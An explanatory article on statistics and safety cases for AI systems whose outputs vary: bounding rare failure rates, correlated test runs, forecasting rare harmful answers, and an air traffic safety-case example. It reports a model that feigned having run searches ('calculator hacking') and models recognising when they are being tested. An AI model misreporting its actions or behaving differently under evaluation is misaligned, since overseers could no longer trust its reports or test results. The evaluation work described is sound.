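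Small tests can miss real but rare failures. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which software made an agent's tools fail at random, at rates chosen by the experimenters. At the three lowest rates, from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10,000, no tool failed in any of 90 batches. This isn't surprising, because each batch had at most 50 trials, and a batch of 50 has a 95% chance of containing no failure even at 1 in 1,000.

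A clean test record can be quite good evidence about common failures but almost worthless for rare ones. Kaur (2026) calculates the difference in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers at some rate or at half that rate, and then sees 520 clean tests. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the tester should now be 93% sure of the lower one. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the tester should be only 56% sure. At 0.01% and 0.005%, the figure is 51%, barely above the 50% the tester started with.

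Kaur, who works for a security company, also argues that better tests help more than additional ones. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If ordinary tests find harm 0.1% of the time in the unsafe model and 0.05% of the time in the safe one, one failed attack by this team is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary tests that find no harm. These numbers are invented to show the principle, and a real team would first have to find out how often its attacks succeed against safe models.

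### Fifty runs of the same input

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and repeated runs of one input are usually not independent. If the input is hard, all its runs are more likely to fail. The within-input correlation ρ measures this, as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between inputs:

ρ = Var[p(x)] / (p̄(1 − p̄))

Here p̄ is the average failure rate. For agent A, which was equally likely to fail on every task, ρ is 0. For agent B, whose result on a given task never changed, ρ is 1, so a second run of the same task adds no information.

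Suppose a tester runs m inputs k times each. Record every run as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and let σ² be the variance of one result. The variance of the total is the sum of the mk separate variances plus the covariances between runs. Runs of different inputs have no covariance. Each input has k(k − 1) ordered pairs of runs, and each pair has covariance ρσ². So

Var(total) = mkσ² + mk(k − 1)ρσ² = mkσ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

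With independent runs it would be mkσ². The factor in square brackets is called the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits to work by Kish on surveys in 1965. Dividing by it gives the equivalent number of independent trials, as in Kohli's formula for a panel of judges:

n_eff = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With 100 inputs, 50 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, this is 5,000/25.5, or about 196.

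| Test plan (ρ = 0.5) | Runs | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100 inputs, once each | 100 | 100 |
| 100 inputs, 5 times each | 500 | 167 |
| 100 inputs, 50 times each | 5,000 | 196 |
| 5,000 inputs, once each | 5,000 | 5,000 |

If a tester runs each of 100 inputs 50 times, and outcomes on the same input have a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 runs give about as much information about the failure rate as 196 independent runs. More repeats of the same inputs can't raise that number above 100/0.5, or 200. If none of the 5,000 runs failed, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 1.5%, rather than the 0.06% the tester would get by treating every run as independent.

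In practice, repeated outputs for the same input can be correlated enough to matter. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times. On one set of items, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and prompt.

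Correcting for this correlation is harder when no test fails, because results that are all zero have no variance from which to estimate ρ. The tester has to take ρ from an earlier test in which something failed, or assume the worst case, in which some inputs always fail and the others never do. If 1% of inputs always fail, a random set of 100 has a 37% chance of missing all of them, however many times each input is run.

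### A million uses

A failure that is very unlikely in one use can be likely over a whole deployment. If each use has a one-in-a-million chance of failure and uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%. A 1% failure rate gives about the same chance over 100 runs. The one-in-a-million rate averages one failure per million uses, but some stretches of a million have none and others have two or more.

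To have a 95% chance of no failures in N uses, the failure rate has to be below about 0.051/N. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3N/0.051, or 58N, tests without a failure. A company that expects a million uses would have to run about 58 million tests, which is impractical if each test costs as much as a use.

For tasks with several steps, the number of tests needed also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that might carry out a dangerous task, such as acquiring its own computing resources. Testers split the task into four steps and run the agent ten times from the start of each step, and it never completes any of them. The testers want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task in real use.

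If a failed step sends the agent back to the beginning, this record is good enough for 169 single-step attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record is good enough for only 10, because the agent no longer needs four successes in a row. Many agents can save files and continue later, so a tester who assumes a fresh start after each failure could badly underestimate the risk.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

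Since nobody can test 58 times as much as the public uses a system, researchers have tried to get more information from tests that don't fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer. Two requests may both get a refusal when tested, even if one has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a harmful answer and the other has a 1 in a billion chance.

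They convert each request's probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ. Extending the line gives the score that only one request in n should exceed, −(ln n + b)/a, and converting it back gives a probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions, though not all.

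Suppose a test of 1,000 requests gives the first two rows of this table. From the first row to the second, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend follows a straight line, −ln p falls by another third with each further factor of ten.

| Share of requests at least this risky | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
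| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The 1,000 test requests would probably have produced no harmful answers, but the forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 requests would probably include one with a nearly 2% chance of producing a harmful answer.

Jones's team, most of whom work at Anthropic, used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The requests, which were written automatically, asked for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

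To save computation, the experiments mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling. Other sentences with the same content didn't count. The forecasts also worked fairly well in a smaller experiment with sampled answers. The method assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same source, and the largest deployments in the experiments were only about a thousand times the size of the test.

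Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They altered the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each was 1,000 times less likely under the original. The estimated rate of harmful answers for the original model is then 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000, from only 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model can't use it.

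The forecast can be badly wrong if the test lacks some rare kind of request. Suppose one request in 5,000 is of a kind that the model handles much worse. A test of 1,000 requests has an 82% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about 20. The line fitted to ordinary requests does not account for them. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

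One proposal is to train the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial tests, a password game and a simulated maze with traps, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. However, the training still needs examples of the rare inputs, which a developer is most likely to lack.

### Checking a forecast against real use

OpenAI has compared such predictions with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies. After the release, the team did the same count in real conversations.

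Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming it would misbehave as often as its predecessor, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

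Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real service. Williams and colleagues estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect simulation. This is encouraging for common misbehaviour, but they acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

### A billion hours

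Requirements for the most critical software, such as parts of an airliner's flight controls, may allow less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 342 years.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recall that requirements of this kind led them to write *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), where they argued that testing cannot demonstrate such rates. Butler and Finelli came to a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

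Butler and Finelli also examined two possible ways around the problem. One is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, but these still require far too much testing. The other is to run several separately written programs. If two programs each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But confirming their independence by experiment would require testing the pair for billions of hours, and the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did not fail independently.

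Bayesian statistics doesn't help somebody who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate. Suppose an engineer considers every failure rate equally plausible and then sees t hours without a failure. The chance of a further s hours without one is t/(t + s), so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%.

These arguments apply only to extremely low failure rates. A company that can tolerate one wrong refund in 10,000 can run 30,000 tests. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but states that it can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

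### Adding what the engineers already know

The usual reply to Littlewood and Strigini is that engineers already know how they built a system and what they have verified about it. This knowledge is hard to turn into numbers, because ordinary Bayesian statistics needs a probability for every possible failure rate. An engineer who makes up the probabilities they don't know may get a result that is too optimistic.

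Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000". It considers every complete set of probabilities that agrees with the statement and uses the one that gives the worst result. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes this method for neural networks.

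Suppose the requirement is a failure rate of at most p, and the engineers have confidence θ in a stricter rate ε. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε if they are right and only just above p if they are wrong, because those values make a clean record least helpful. After n clean trials, their confidence that the system meets the requirement is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

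With p at 1 in 10,000 and ε at 1 in 100,000, the number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on θ:

| Confidence before testing | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

Good prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed. The danger, shown in the last row, is that an engineer who is confident enough beforehand doesn't need to test at all. And even with this method, showing a rate of one failure per billion hours is impractical. An engineer with 90% prior confidence in a rate of one per 10 billion hours would still need about 830 million hours of testing without a failure.

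The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can justify the prior confidence. A figure of 90% may be modest for a short program with a formal proof. For a neural network, Zhao and colleagues suggest using evidence from its development, such as the choice of training data and formal checks that small changes to an input don't change the answer. Turning that evidence into a percentage still takes judgement, and two assessors could reasonably disagree by enough to change the number of tests by tens of thousands. The method also assumes independent trials and a fixed mix of inputs, which the team lists as open problems.

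### From pictures to a vehicle

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues apply a related approach to a simulated underwater vehicle that uses a neural network to recognise what is in its camera images. They start from a safety target for the whole vehicle and list what could go wrong. They then use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, to work out how often the network can be wrong if the vehicle is to meet that target.

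They then estimate the network's chance of misclassifying a random input in use. This combines two measurements: how often each kind of picture occurs, which engineers call the operational profile, and how often the network gives a wrong label to small variations of such a picture. The real calculation divides the possible pictures into many small regions, but three invented kinds are enough to show how it works:

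| Kind of picture | Share of pictures | Wrong labels | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Murky water | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Near darkness | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| All pictures | 100% | | 0.38% |

More than half of the errors come from the darkest 1% of pictures, so extra tests would be most useful there. If the vehicle moved to deeper water, where 10% of pictures were nearly dark and 81% were clear, the error rate would rise to about 2.2% without any change to the network.

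A collision might take ten misread pictures in a row, so the fault tree needs the chance of a long run of errors. The error rate for single pictures isn't enough to calculate this, because successive errors are often correlated, as they were in the landing recordings.

### When the figures stop applying

All these calculations describe the system under test conditions, so they may not apply if the inputs change. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword harmful requests in 25 ways, without designing the rewordings to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the riskiest rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer by Microsoft's Phi-4 model from about 1 in a million to 19%. A typical rewording would have less effect than the worst of 25, but real users will try far more than 25.

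A different model or server also needs its own test. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka note that a hosting company can change what runs under the same model name at any time. An operator who needs the figures to stay valid has to control the server, or repeat some of the tests regularly and accept that a change may go unnoticed between tests.

The judge of success may be wrong as well. If it misses a share m of failures at random, the bound after n clean trials rises from 3/n to

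3 / (n(1 − m))

A judge that misses half of all failures therefore doubles the bound. If it always misses one kind of failure, the test gives no bound on that kind. False alarms also matter when failures are rare. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000. If it checks 10,000 answers to each request, and all of them are safe, it would still flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. Some of the 74% in the Llama experiment may be false alarms, and Angell's team acknowledges that its automated judge can make mistakes. People should read at least the flagged answers before anyone relies on such a figure.

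The most worrying case is a system that behaves differently when tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own conversations came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of traditional test records as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. This shows that the model can tell them apart when asked, but it doesn't show that the model does so during a test. However, in two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, its written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

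If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, all the trials share the same cause of success, and Kaur points out that adding more of them hardly helps. The 30,000 clean trials would then count as closer to one trial than to 30,000. Making the tests more realistic helps more. In OpenAI's simulated conversations, signs that the model recognised a test were within a factor of 2.6 of their frequency in real use. Agents are harder to test this way, because a realistic test also has to imitate the files, websites and other software they use. Williams's team imitated these for a coding agent, then had another model pick the real record from a pair. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time with a basic imitation and 49.5% of the time with the best one, where guessing would give 50%.

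## Can a safety case accept varying solutions?

A test result can support a decision only when an argument connects the two. If an agent completes 30,000 runs without a failure, an engineer still has to explain why those runs resemble real use, why the judge of success is reliable, and why the resulting bound on the failure rate is low enough. In a safety case, the engineer writes this argument down so that others can look for its weak points.

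### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a fact that people can check, such as a test record, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Large claims rest on smaller ones, and each of the smallest rests directly on evidence.

Suppose a company claims that its support agent never refunds more than the customer paid. It argues that a fixed rule compares every refund with the price of the order, and its evidence is a proof that the rule's code is correct. The argument also depends on a side claim that no refund can reach the bank without passing the rule. If the company doesn't support the side claim, the safety case should list it as an assumption.

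Bloomfield and colleagues record challenges to a safety case in the case itself and call them defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a bank record of a £60 refund for a £40 kettle. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the claim but doesn't show that it is false. For example, a reviewer might notice that the rule compares two numbers without checking that they are in the same currency. The company could then add a currency check, narrow the claim to orders in pounds, or leave the doubt on record and explain why it is tolerable.

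Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict, and they accept remaining doubts only if the risk is negligible. They report an objection from Koopman, who writes on the safety of self-driving cars, that nobody can fully predict an open world such as a public road. They reply that engineers can still write down what they can't characterise, and then monitor it or accept it as a known risk.

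### Where conventional cases rely on repetition

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that conventional safety cases depend on predictability, so that "the same inputs produce the same outputs". When this holds, an engineer who has tested an input can rely on the result until the design changes. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes the same reliance on predictability in business software, where testers usually compare the output with a single expected answer.

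Conventional safety cases have always allowed for chance. Hardware wears out at unpredictable times, so engineers routinely include figures for how often it is likely to fail. An engineer who can't say when a particular valve will stick may still know that valves of this type stick about once in 10,000 uses. If a pipe has two such valves and either can stop the flow, both will stick together about once in 100 million uses, provided that no shared cause, such as frost, affects them both.

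Sampling is easier to deal with than a sticking valve in one respect, because the network itself computes the probabilities for a given input and an engineer can repeat the run as often as necessary. The harder problem, which deterministic networks share, is that nobody knows how the chance of failure changes from one input to the next. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that uncertainty alone doesn't set AI systems apart. The difference is that developers discover many of a model's abilities and faults only after training it.

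A safety case can therefore accept chance in principle. People disagree about what else it needs before it can accept a system that varies.

### Should repeatability come first?

Some engineers would refuse to assess a system until it gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Their best argument is that faults are easier to trace in a repeatable system. If a reviewer reports that the agent turned one aircraft towards another, its developers have to find the cause and show that they have removed it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that when a system's outputs vary, developers may be unable to tell whether a failure came from a real defect, from sampling or from the environment.

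Saving seeds and tool replies addresses much of this argument, which also assumes that tested inputs come up again. In air traffic control they hardly ever do, because no two moments have the same aircraft in exactly the same positions, at the same speeds and in the same wind. A guarantee that the agent will repeat its answer to a tested input is therefore almost useless there.

The configuration (the weights, the sampling settings, the software around the model and the limits on its use) does have to stay fixed. If it changes, the probabilities may change, and earlier tests no longer describe the system.

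### Is the outcome all that matters?

Others would ignore the solution and judge only the outcome. Two good controllers faced with the same traffic may give different instructions, and nobody regards that as a defect. Burton's safety contract also constrains the output without naming a single correct one. A system meets it if, for every input i,

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here A stands for the assumptions about the environment, G for the guarantee, and M(i) for the system's output. M includes any filter that follows the network, so an error that the filter corrects doesn't count as a failure. Writing M(i) implies that each input has only one output. For a system that samples, the random draw s has to be included as well:

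A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i, s)) for every i and every s

This is the every-output claim in Burton's notation, and nothing in it requires two draws to give the same solution.

The hard part is writing a good enough G. Burton's example, "detect a pedestrian in the road", doesn't specify how far away the pedestrian may be, how much of the body may be hidden, or how many misses in a row the car can tolerate.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called AMLAS, which has six stages (scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment) that each produce part of the safety case. The method allows some variation. Training is partly random, so training the same network several times gives different models, and the developer may choose any that meets the requirements.

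In the main example, a camera system has to detect stop signs in 95% of the pictures taken within 80 metres of one. A car at 30 miles an hour covers that distance in about six seconds, so at ten pictures a second the system gets about 60 pictures of each sign and may miss the sign in three of them. Scattered misses are harmless because the software that decides when to brake combines many pictures.

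For training and testing, however, Paterson and colleagues translate the requirement into an average score over a set of pictures. Like the average claim in the benefits example, this score can hide repeated failures on the same cases. A system could score 95% while missing the same five of 100 signs in every picture of them. AMLAS requires the developer to justify the translation, which would have to include ruling out such failures.

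Variation between successive outputs can be just as dangerous. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, so it never correctly predicted her path. The software could have met a requirement to detect something in each picture and still had this fault.

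A good outcome can also be luck. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), software agents take an adapted version of the basic course for trainee controllers at NATS. Instructors watch three 30-minute simulations and write a report on each. As the profession does with people, they assess the quality of the planning and controlling as well as how often two aircraft came too close.

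### Letting a simpler part carry the claim

Bloomfield and Rushby let the learned part vary because they don't rely on it. Let F be a checker that releases the network's output y if it satisfies G, and otherwise releases a fallback that does. Then

G(i, F(i, M(i, s))) holds for every i and every s

whatever the network does. The proof needs no knowledge of the network, only of F, which can be short, conventional and repeatable.

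One example is an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can tell where the aircraft is, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back at the edge. Nuclear power stations have a similar arrangement without AI. One system runs the plant, a second steps in to keep it within limits, and a third shuts it down. The second system keeps shutdowns rare, and only the third has to meet the strictest standard.

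Like any filter, F depends on accurate measurements of the situation i. The proof also requires a fallback that always satisfies G, and there may not be one in a crowded sector.

When the stakes are high, this is still the most convincing of the three approaches, because testing outcomes directly can't establish very low failure rates and repeatability doesn't establish failure rates at all. Testing outcomes may well be enough when the stakes are modest, as with small refunds.

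### A worked argument for air traffic

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a hypothetical trial of a learned agent in one sector of airspace over England. The agent, a tiny neural network with about 8,320 parameters, learned by trial and error in a simulator. It recommends turns, climbs and descents, and a human controller approves each one. The case study concerns only whether people can understand the recommendations, so it isn't a safety case.

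Suppose a later version issues instructions itself. It samples a plan for every aircraft in the sector, and a conventional checker predicts the resulting paths, then releases or rejects the plan. After three rejections, a human controller takes over.

The top claim might be that, in this sector and within stated limits on traffic and weather, the system causes at most ten losses of separation in a million hours of operation. (All the figures in this example are invented.) By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, without a loss. The safety case instead divides the ten among the ways in which a loss could happen:

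| How separation could be lost | Losses allowed per million hours |
|---|---|
| A plan meets the written definition of an acceptable plan but is unsafe | 3 |
| The checker releases a plan that doesn't meet the definition | 3 |
| Aircraft follow instructions from different plans | 2 |
| The fallback fails when it is needed | 2 |

The case also needs a side claim that the table is complete. The claims that the tests match real use and that the deployed configuration is the one tested have no allowances of their own. If either is false, the figures in the table are unreliable.

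#### The acceptable set is right

Keeping aircraft 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart is the minimum. Carvell and colleagues explain that NATS also teaches trainees to work so that aircraft should stay apart even if nobody issues another instruction.

Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same level, 40 miles apart and each at 480 knots. They will be within 5 miles of each other in about 131 seconds. A plan to wait a minute and then tell one of them to climb would work, since the pilot needs 10 seconds to respond and the climb takes 40. But if the radio fails during that minute, the aircraft may collide. The definition of an acceptable plan should therefore exclude this one and require the instruction to be given immediately.

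The evidence would come from experienced controllers, who look for unsafe plans that meet the definition, and from simulations of accepted plans with strong winds and pilots who respond slowly. The most serious challenge is that controllers know things they have never written down, and no test can show that a list of conditions is complete. A definition might leave out, for instance, that the next sector expects aircraft at an agreed level.

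#### Released instructions fall within it

Suppose the agent proposes 60 plans an hour and one in 10,000 is unsafe, which makes 6,000 unsafe plans in a million hours. The checker is allowed to release three of them, or one in 2,000. As evidence that it meets this limit, the developers could prove that the code matches the definition and run the checker on 6,000 unsafe plans from a simulator without a miss, which is far easier than 34 years of flying.

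But if one plan in 100 is unsafe during thunderstorms, the same checker releases 300 unsafe plans per million hours of storms. So a reviewer should ask for the agent's record in the worst conditions the safety case covers.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a stricter option, which gives the learned agent no credit. The safety case would then have to assume that all 60 million plans could be unsafe, so the checker could miss only one in 20 million. Testing the checker to that standard would take 60 million unsafe plans. It might be possible to simulate that many, but the simulator is unlikely to be accurate enough for the result to mean much. Most safety cases will therefore have to give the agent some credit, which requires evidence about the agent as well as the checker.

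#### Instructions are not mixed

Two plans can each be safe while a mixture of them is not, as with the two aircraft that were both delayed. How exposed an agent is to this risk depends on how it plans. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) compares an agent called Hawk, which plans only its next instruction, with one called Falcon, which plans for all the aircraft at once. A joint plan may depend on every aircraft following its part.

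The release software can number each plan and refuse to send instructions from two plans at once. It is conventional code, so engineers can check every sequence of events in a model of it. But a plan may be only partly delivered, because the radio delivers instructions one at a time and a pilot may decline one. A plan with six instructions has 2⁶, or 64, possible combinations of delivered and undelivered instructions. If the software sends them in a fixed order and waits for each read-back, only seven are possible: none delivered, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all six. The checker can then test whether the aircraft would stay apart if the sequence stopped at each of those points.

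#### The fallback is available

If the agent has to hand over once every 100 hours, that makes 10,000 handovers in a million hours, and no more than two of them are allowed to fail. Showing a failure rate of one in 5,000 takes about 15,000 successful handovers in a simulator, with real controllers who don't know when the next one will come.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* raises the main doubt about this. Decades of research in aviation and other fields have found that people who only watch an automated system lose track of the situation. A controller who has had nothing to do for 99 hours may need several minutes to understand the traffic, and handovers are most likely when the traffic is difficult.

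Under the strict definition of an acceptable plan, the last released plan keeps the aircraft apart without further instructions, but only until another aircraft enters the sector. The safety case therefore needs evidence that controllers can take over before then, or that the neighbouring sector can hold back new arrivals.

#### The tests match real use

Most of this evidence comes from a simulator, which needs its own case. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) begin one for the simulator that NATS and its university partners use to train and test agents. Their top claim is that the simulator is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. They would support this by showing that its predictions contain an aircraft's real path as often as they should, and that its simulated flights are as varied as real ones. They don't yet claim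 to have shown this, and they leave safety out of the case because the simulator is for research and training.

The simulator's radar data arrives every six seconds. In that time, an aircraft at 480 knots flies 0.8 nautical miles. A checker that ignores the delay could approve a plan that shows aircraft 5 miles apart on the screen when they are actually closer.

A harder challenge is that the agent was trained on complete, clean data, while live radar can have gaps and flight plans can be out of date. The agent and the controller might both miss these faults. The developers could replay recorded faults in the simulator to test whether a monitor detects them and hands control back to the controller.

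#### The deployed configuration is the one tested

AMLAS treats this as a separate stage. In the stop-sign example, the car's small computer needs a lighter version of the software that stores the network's weights less precisely, so Paterson and colleagues repeat the verification on that computer. For the air traffic agent, the configuration also includes the temperature, the checker, the retry limit and the rules for releasing plans. Evidence would include a digital fingerprint of each file and the results of repeating the tests on the live hardware.

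If an update replaces the agent, the safety case needs a new measurement of how often plans are unsafe, even if the checker stays the same and the new agent's plans look better. The checker's allowance was based on only one plan in 10,000 being unsafe, and that rate may not hold for the new agent.

### Starting small

Even with all this evidence, nobody can be sure of the top claim before operation begins. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to build confidence, which they call bootstrapping. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no relevant faults, a period of testing without a failure makes it likely that the next ten periods of that length will also be failure-free. One sector operates for about 8,800 hours a year, so about 880 hours of failure-free testing would support the first year. Experience from that year would support a longer period or more sectors.

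The method works only if the prior confidence is justified. Bloomfield and Rushby accept Koopman's point that the earliest users bear more risk than later ones, but consider this ethical as long as the initial risk is tolerable. For the air traffic agent, 95% confidence is hard to justify. The checker might warrant it, but a network trained by trial and error probably wouldn't.

### What would break the argument

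The most basic failure is an incomplete definition of the acceptable set. Paterson and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had used AMLAS. During clinical trials and clinical use, people found a hazard that the design team had missed. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map. A filter based on the original definition wouldn't have caught this, because the diagnosis was correct. Varying solutions may make such gaps easier to find, since some will reach parts of the set that nobody had thought about, but it is much better to find the gaps in a simulator than in use.

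The argument also fails if the filter makes the same mistakes as the model. Suppose an out-of-date flight plan shows an aircraft turning left at the next waypoint when it will fly straight on. The model plans around the left turn, and the filter approves the plan because it uses the same data. Sampling another plan doesn't help, because the filter will approve that one for the same reason. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) examines a filter for small drones that are supposed to stay 100 metres apart. Each drone relies on positions that the others broadcast, so when satellite positioning gets worse, a filter that uses those positions makes the same errors as the model it checks.

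*Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes existing tools that warn controllers of a predicted loss of separation. These would count as an independent check only if they didn't depend on the same faulty data.

Harm may also come later or build up slowly. Suppose the agent solves most conflicts by delaying an aircraft. Its own sector stays safe, but the delayed aircraft bunch together in the next one, where a tired controller has to separate them. If an accident followed there, it would not appear in the agent's record. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many failures of complex systems to engineers who drew the boundary of the system too narrowly. In this example, the safety case would also have to cover the neighbouring sectors.

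Finally, some outcomes can't be checked in time. Radar shows within minutes whether two aircraft stayed apart, but it may take years to learn whether a loan or a medical treatment was a good idea. A filter then has to test something available immediately, such as whether the treatment follows a guideline. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend monitoring lesser claims for early signs of trouble, such as how often a self-driving car passes within a metre of a pedestrian. For a medical adviser, somebody would first have to show that the early sign predicts the harm.

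### Systems whose outcomes are hard to list

Almost the same argument applies to a refund agent built on a language model as to the air traffic agent. Rules about amounts and recipients define which refunds are acceptable, and the payment software enforces those rules. Identifiers prevent duplicate payments, and an employee is the fallback. But the claim about the deployed configuration is weaker if another company hosts the model and can change it without notice.

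For a general-purpose chatbot, the argument fails at its first claim because nobody can define the acceptable answers to every possible request. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a guard for a model asked to rewrite a text. The guard can't distinguish a user who needs help writing in a second language from one who is hiding plagiarism, because the text may be identical in both cases. A narrower purpose removes some hazards. The designers of a system that gives medical advice, for instance, can block questions about chemical weapons because the system doesn't need to answer them. Burton similarly expects that for many applications, a convincing argument will be possible only if developers narrow the situations the system has to handle.

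Developers of general-purpose models have therefore tried other kinds of top claim. One is that the model cannot do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack. Run-to-run variation makes this claim harder to support, because an attacker needs only one success. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack once in 1,000 attempts. In a test of 100 attempts, all would fail 90% of the time, but an attacker who tried 5,000 times would have an over 99% chance of succeeding at least once. An argument from inability therefore has to consider the model's best performance over many runs, rather than its worst as in the air traffic argument.

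A safety case can also claim that a system is no worse than whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. This claim avoids having to define a perfect answer, but they note that many of the human or automated systems used as baselines never received formal certification. A system that replaces an unreliable committee could therefore meet this standard without being reliable.

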